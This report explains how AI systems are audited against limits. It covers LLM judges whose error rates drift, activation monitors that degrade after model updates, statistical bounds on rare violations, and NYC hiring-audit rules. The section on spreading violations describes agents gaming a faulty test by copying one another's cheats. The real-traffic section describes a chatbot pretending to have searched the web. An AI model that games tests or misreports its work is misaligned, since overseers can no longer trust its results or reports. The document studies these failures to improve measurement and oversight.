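Old labels are a problem for both methods if the judge's error rates change, which can happen when the lender upgrades its assistant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the formula put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12 to 13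 points behind, so the correction increased the error.

The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals. The study used exam questions, so the errors may be smaller or larger for safety rules, but the lender still has good reason to recheck its judge after every upgrade.

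The judge can change too, such as when its provider releases a new version without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the monitored system has changed. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of cases, called anchors. The current judge regularly rescores the anchors, and a betting test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. The monitored system can't affect the anchors, so a real change in that gap must come from the judge. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of cases afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

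Li tested this with 200 anchors, scoring one after every five ordinary cases. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on a second, typically after about 500 cases. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because the lower scores made the system itself look worse. With an allowance of 300 cases, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second. When nothing had changed, the usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores raised false alarms in 75% of runs on the first dataset.

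However, anchors can't show that the judge has become less accurate on a new kind of reply, because the anchors stay the same. They are also poor at detecting tiny changes. Even with the best stake and a 5% false alarm rate, a betting test would need about 61,000 checks of acceptable replies to detect a drop in specificity from 99% to 98.9%.

### Monitors that read a model's internal states

Some operators use activation monitors, which read the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. These monitors are usually small classifiers that take little compute to run. But they depend on how one version of the model represents information, so updating the model can make them inaccurate.

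In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on two small open models, then updated the models and left the monitors unchanged. The monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations, and prompts the model should refuse. Some updates used quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. Others used fine-tuning, which here trained the model further using a small set of added weights. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

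| Update | Cases tested | Large drop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,440 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 240 | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, the monitors for private information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the monitors for prompts to refuse. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of relevant cases that the typical privacy monitor caught fell by 14 percentage points.

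Newly trained monitors recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still in the model's internal numbers. Duan could also repair the old monitors without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and learning to convert the new version's internal numbers into the old version's. This repaired all 111 monitors that needed it. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, but the privacy monitors returned almost exactly to their original level.

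These results cover only two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the much larger models that developers deploy. A stable AUC is also not enough for the correction formula, because specificity at a fixed threshold can fall while the ranking stays the same. Operators should therefore remeasure both error rates after an update.

### When no violation turns up

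If people read 3,000 independent replies and find no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. This follows from the 3/n rule, since an assistant with a 0.1% violation rate has about a 5% chance of producing 3,000 acceptable replies in a row. This upper bound is below the lender's 0.15% limit, but a single violation would raise it to 0.16%, and the lender could no longer show that it complied.

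Stricter limits quickly become impractical to check this way:

| Violation rate to rule out | Independent cases needed, with no violations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

These figures assume that reviewers catch every violation. If they catch only half, the lender needs twice as many cases.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and correcting for the uneven sampling. This helps with foreseeable failures, but a failure caused by a new tool or ability might not appear in any past conversation.

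### Violations that spread between agents

The 3/n rule also requires independent cases, and agents that share their work are not independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated test. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

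Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest solutions. On the first problem, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

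Copying may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%. If some problems made cheating more tempting, cheaters would have more cheating neighbours even if agents didn't influence each other. Smaller experiments that varied what agents saw provide stronger evidence of copying. A single accepted cheat in the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for one model and from 9% to 86% for another, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

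Detecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated too. A monitor could therefore flag nearly every violation without stopping them from spreading.

Clustering reduces how much a sample can reveal. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

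effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of actions, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a cluster. For violations, ρ is the difference between an agent's chance of breaking the rule when another given agent in its cluster does and when that agent doesn't.

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 actions, one from each agent in 40 networks of 250, and finds no violation:

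| Correlation within a network | Effective observations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 2,900 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 740 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 130 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the upper bound. In the last row, either every agent in a network cheats or none does, so the operator has in effect observed only 40 cases. Checking one action from each of 10,000 separate networks would avoid the problem.

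Vaid's results don't give ρ directly, because they compare agents with at least one cheating neighbour to agents with none, and agents far apart in a network probably influence each other less. But even if agents influenced each other only within groups of seven (an agent and its six neighbours), with a correlation of 0.42 to match the 42-point gap, the 10,000 actions would provide only as much information as about 2,800 independent ones.

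The betting tests described earlier remain valid when cases depend on each other, but they test the risk given everything observed so far. Suppose cheating breaks out in 1% of networks and 30% of the agents in those networks cheat. The average rate over all networks is 0.3%, which would meet a 1% limit, but the risk within an outbreak is 30%. An alarm during an outbreak is therefore correct for that network at that moment. The operator has to decide in advance whether the limit applies to the average over all networks or to the current risk in each one.

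### What developers have measured in real traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that small differences in measurement could change these numbers significantly.

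These figures describe users' messages, not the model's mistakes. For mistakes in real traffic, OpenAI gave only relative changes. It estimated that the share of replies falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65% to 80%. A 65% drop could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, so it doesn't show whether the model meets a fixed limit.

Williams and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used a language model to judge the last reply in each conversation. In "calculator hacking", for example, ChatGPT uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The judging model flagged this in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4.

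At such low rates, the judge's errors matter a great deal. Wrongly flagging one acceptable reply in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000. The researchers checked their judges beforehand, but they calculate the rates directly from the judges' verdicts and acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect.

To protect privacy, the study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing identifying information, and published only aggregate results. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, employees, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and other companies' software. The rates may therefore be quite different for agents or business users.

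The study's main purpose was to predict misbehaviour before release. The researchers took earlier conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but the prediction for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service. Rates also changed while a single model was deployed, often by more than they changed between successive models, though OpenAI was adjusting its systems during that time. A rate measured at release may therefore be inaccurate a few weeks later.

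Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could replace private ones, which outside researchers can't see, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had OpenAI's models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations that people had agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in at least about 200,000 private conversations per model. Nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11 of the private rate, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones but not to verify a precise limit. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the others.

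A targeted search finds more violations than a random sample for the same effort. OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for model behaviour. Targeted search is better for finding new problems than for estimating the overall violation rate.

IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding-agent sessions over five months and found none at the highest severity level, while about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The 3/n rule gives a very low upper bound on the rate of severe misbehaviour, but only if the sessions were independent and the monitor could recognise every severe case. The lack of highest-severity alerts can't establish either condition.

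## What an audit can conclude: violated, met or undetermined

An audit needs three verdicts because failing to find a violation doesn't show that there is none. Suppose an auditor calculates lower and upper bounds on the quantity the constraint limits. The verdict is "violated" if the lower bound is above the limit, "met" if the upper bound is at or below it, and "undetermined" if the limit lies between the two.

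If the auditor tests one month's 1,000 loans and allows a 5% chance of error for each verdict, 117 or more defaults establish that the lender's risk is above 10%, and 84 or fewer establish that it isn't. A month with 103 defaults is therefore undetermined, while the 80 defaults at release gave a verdict of "met". With 12,000 loans, only observed default rates between about 9.5% and 10.5% are undetermined.

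One month of loans may not be enough to show that a compliant lender complies. If a lender's true risk is 8%, a one-month audit establishes compliance only about 70% of the time. If the true risk is 11%, the audit establishes the violation only about 25% of the time. An auditor who treated every other result as compliance would clear the lender with 11% risk in about three months out of four.

### The reversed test

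The ordinary betting test starts from the assumption that the constraint is met and raises an alarm only when the losses provide enough evidence against it. The limit on false alarms protects compliant systems but doesn't limit the chance of missing a violation. A monitor that received no data would never raise an alarm, and at a true default rate of 11%, the lender's record could look much like a compliant lender's for more than five months.

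Similarly, a decision threshold that hasn't triggered an alarm in the parallel tests of Timans and colleagues may still violate the limit, because there may not be enough evidence against it yet.

To establish compliance, the auditor has to presume a violation and see whether the data refute it. An imaginary supporter of the lender starts with one unit of money and bets that the risk is below the limit ε. After each loss z_t, her wealth becomes

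M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(ε − z_t)),

where λ_t is her stake. She profits from repayments and loses money on defaults. If the true risk is 8% and she uses the best stake, each repayment multiplies her wealth by 1.022 and each default multiplies it by 0.8. The auditor accepts that the lender complies when her wealth reaches 1/δ, or 20 if δ is 5%.

| True default rate (limit 10%) | Loans needed to show compliance |
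|---|---|
| 5% | 180 |
| 8% | 1,260 |
| 9% | 5,200 |
| 10% | At most a 5% chance of ever showing it |

The lender can run both tests at 5% each without doubling the chance of a wrong verdict. A fixed risk is either within the limit or above it, so only one of the two verdicts can be wrong.

That argument, like any promise about the future, assumes a fixed risk. Timans and colleagues explain that if the distribution of cases never changes, there is only one risk to learn about, so a threshold that passes the reversed test is safe from then on. The list of approved thresholds can therefore only grow. They find that this assurance doesn't hold when the data change. The lender might pass after 1,260 loans, and then rents might push its default risk from 8% to 11%. The evidence for the pass would be as strong as before, but it would apply only to the earlier 8% risk.

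If the risk varied during the test, the supporter's success shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point. A verdict of "met" should therefore give a date and the period it covers, such as "loans made in June". Extending the verdict to today's loans requires an assumption about how fast the risk can change, like the allowance that Deng adds to old fraud labels.

### Who bears the cost of doubt

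When the verdict is undetermined, someone bears the risk of a wrong presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, that risk falls on the people whom a violation would harm. For example, at a true default rate of 11%, the roughly 5,500 loans that the lender makes before the alarm include about 55 more defaults than the limit allows.

Presuming a violation hurts the lender and the customers it could have served. A lender with a true default rate of 9% needs about 5,200 completed loans to show that it complies, which it can't get without lending. If the regulator allows a pilot of 200 loans a month instead of the usual 1,000, the pilot would take 26 months, plus up to a year for the last labels to arrive. Of the 800 people who miss out on a loan each month, about 730 would have repaid.

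Presuming compliance makes sense when mistakes are small and reversible, or when whatever would replace the system is no better. Halting a credit model does little good if the loan officers who replace it make more errors and nobody measures them.

The case for presuming a violation is strongest when the harm can't be undone. Presuming a violation also gives operators a reason to keep records, which they usually control. Under a presumption of compliance, an operator benefits from keeping few records. For example, a lender that never records anyone's group can hardly be shown to have an unlawful gap between groups. Under a presumption of violation, those missing records count against the lender.

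That argument fails when the operator can't get the evidence. Many US lenders are not allowed to record applicants' race, so they could never rebut a presumption of unfairness, however fairly they behaved. The presumption is also harder on small firms. A lender that makes 100 loans a month needs ten times as long as one that makes 1,000 to gather the same amount of evidence about its default rate.

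The burden of proof can also shift. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes rules under which a discriminatory impact leads to liability unless specific evidence shows that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. California's freeway ban similarly shifted the burden to Waymo, which now has to show that its driverless cars can handle construction zones. Shifting the burden only after a violation spares most operators from having to prove compliance, but it doesn't protect the people harmed by that first violation.

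### Combining the two kinds of uncertainty

More data can settle only some undetermined verdicts. In the earlier example of random errors in group labels, the recorded approval gap is 9 points (57% against 48%), the limit is 10, and each recorded group has 1,000 applicants. If a share e of the labels in each group is wrong, the true gap is the recorded gap divided by 1 − 2e.

The auditor first accounts for sampling uncertainty. With 1,000 applicants per group, the 95% interval for the recorded gap is 4.6 to 13.4 points. The auditor then corrects this interval for every label error rate that the evidence allows, and keeps the lowest and highest results. If between 10% and 20% of the labels are wrong, the lowest is 4.6/0.8, or about 6 points, and the highest is 13.4/0.6, or about 22 points. Whichever of these error rates is correct, the interval corrected for it has a 95% chance of containing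 the true gap. The combined range includes that interval, so its chance is at least 95%.

| Share of labels that are wrong | True gap, 1,000 applicants per group | True gap, unlimited applicants | Verdict with unlimited applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6 to 13.4 points | 9 points | Met |
| 10% to 20% | 5.8 to 22.3 points | 11.25 to 15 points | Violated |
| 0% to 20% | 4.6 to 22.3 points | 9 to 15 points | Undetermined |

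All three verdicts are undetermined with 1,000 applicants per group. If the error rate is between 10% and 20%, the lender only needs more applicants. About 19,000 per group, or 19 months of applications, would raise the bottom of the range above 10 points.

If the error rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, no number of applicants is enough to settle the verdict. This is identification uncertainty, which the lender can reduce only by learning more about the labels. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. If the lender randomly chose 100 people from each recorded group and checked their true group, the results would typically show that the error rate is at least 8%. Even at 8%, a recorded gap of exactly 9 points means a true gap of 10.7 points, which violates the limit. Those 200 checks would do more to settle the verdict than a million more applications, though the lender would still need enough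 applicants to measure the recorded gap precisely.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group, each sex and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can satisfy the audit requirement whatever the audit finds. Readers often compare the ratios with the four-fifths threshold from federal guidelines.

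Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors must report how many people have an unknown race or sex, but they leave those people out of the impact ratios. They can't infer the missing race or sex from other information, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The rule also lets auditors omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

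The department's worked example shows how much these rules can matter. The tool selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. But the calculation leaves out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, and the White selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

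In the same example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The group makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could omit the ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this exclusion systematically leaves out some of the groups most vulnerable to bias, such as Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The criticism is fair, but publishing 0.789 as a finding of bias would also be misleading. With 17 people, the accurate verdict is "undetermined". The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) come close to requiring that verdict, because the auditor must identify which groups can be analyzed with the available data and which are out of scope.

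Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

For audits that disclosed the number of missing people, the team then calculated how low and how high each ratio could be. If all the missing people could belong to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could be. Gerchick and colleagues consider it unlikely that all the missing people belong to one group, so the first assumption makes the ranges too wide. But they hold the other groups' selection rates fixed, which can make the ranges too narrow.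 Their reading of earlier research suggests that the second assumption is also unlikely to hold. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that many apparently good ratios are undetermined.

Some auditors nevertheless announced a clear result. One declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rule allows when real records are too few. In some cases the test data were randomly generated scores, which provide no evidence about how the tool treats people.

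Auditors may pool data from several employers and types of job, which can also hide a violation. Suppose a tool selects 40% of group A applicants for warehouse jobs and 40% for sales jobs. In group B, it selects 20 of 100 warehouse applicants and 180 of 400 sales applicants. Group B's overall rate is also 40%, so the pooled ratio is 1.0, although the ratio for warehouse jobs is 0.5. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

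It is often unclear whether employers comply with the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call this problem *Null Compliance*. Employers have wide discretion over whether their tools are covered, so the absence of a published audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained funding, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities.

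### When rerunning an audit changes its advice

Many audits also recommend a way to reduce unfairness. Tomar (current version July 2026) tested how stable these recommendations are by simulating audits with US census data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for improving it and used a fixed rule to recommend one. One rule chose the method with the smallest gap in error rates between groups, provided its accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the ordinary model's.

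Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. When Tomar reran the audits with complete labels and a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons, so the first result doesn't establish that missing labels make audits unreliable.

Only the setting with no labels exceeded this baseline, with the recommendation changing 60.2% of the time. Two of the methods need group labels to have any effect, so without them they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training. The audit broke these ties alphabetically and often recorded a change in recommendation when only the method's name had changed. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

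Tomar hid labels only from the methods that train or adjust the models. The audit always used complete labels to measure the gaps and choose a method. The study therefore shows how missing labels affect the choice of method, but not how they affect an auditor's ability to measure a gap, which is the problem the lender and New York face. Tomar acknowledges this limit.

The comparison with reruns is also uneven because each rerun drew a new sample of people, while each hidden-label audit used the same people as its complete-label counterpart. Some of the 53.8% is therefore sampling variation, and a rerun on the same people would probably change the recommendation less often. Tomar calls this the main threat to the finding. The high figure is still a reason for caution about relying on a single audit's recommendation. Many of the changes were between methods that performed almost equally well.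 Requiring a lead of at least 1 percentage point cut the 37.3% to 18.1%.

The study also found that a method can narrow a gap by making the model worse for everyone. Setting separate cut-offs for each group reduced the gap in error rates across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but it lowered both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 points. An audit that checked only the gap could report "met" despite this loss of accuracy.

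Tomar proposes that audit reports disclose nine items, grouped under three questions:

| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All the candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them; which candidates make identical predictions |
| What is the comparison worth? | How often a rerun with complete labels changes the result; how many labels were available; who lost labels, and whether at random |
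| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and White men; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

New York's rules already require some of the nine items on Tomar's list, such as the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. Tomar knows of no standard that requires the rerun rate, the check for identical predictions or the identity of the worst-served group. These are easy to add because they need no new demographic data. But Tomar hasn't yet tested the list with regulators, and it doesn't include a range for the gap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing such ranges, along with selection rates for people who didn't disclose their race or sex. The lender's auditor would need the range to reach any of the three verdicts.

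### What each verdict can justify

A verdict of "violated" justifies restricting the system, but the restriction can be limited to the cases causing the violation. If the student campaign has pushed the default rate to 11%, the lender could bring it down to 9% without stopping all lending, by capping borrowers with short credit histories at 40% of its loans. It would then have to recheck the approval gap, since the cap might affect one group more than the other. If nobody knows which cases cause the violation, or if the harm is severe, stopping the system entirely is easier to defend.

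A verdict of "met" justifies continuing to use the system until a stated date or an important change, such as retraining the model or serving a new kind of customer. The system then needs a new audit with new data. New York requires an audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found that some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

If the verdict is undetermined, the lender should buy the evidence that could settle it. A useful first step is to recalculate the verdict as if the data were unlimited. If it would still be undetermined, more cases of the same kind are a waste of money. A combined score for the quality of the evidence, like Solozobov's, doesn't show which of these purchases to make:

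| Why the verdict is undetermined | Evidence to buy |
|---|---|
| Too few applicants | More applications of the same kind |
| Unknown error rate in group labels | A random check of people's true groups |
| Unknown repayment among rejected applicants | A small share of random approvals |
| Unknown error rate of a model judge | Human readings of a random sample of replies |

The lender also needs a rule for what to do until the evidence arrives. Suppose restricting a compliant system would cost $30,000 a month, and leaving a violating one unrestricted would cost $90,000. Restriction has the lower expected cost if the probability of a violation is above 25%. But if the doubt comes from an unknown label error rate, the data can't be used to estimate that probability, and the decision depends on what the lender or its regulator presumes. The lender and regulator should agree on that presumption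 before the audit, when neither knows whom it will favour. They should also set a deadline, because if the lender knows that the restriction will apply automatically after, say, three months without the label checks, it gains nothing by delaying them.
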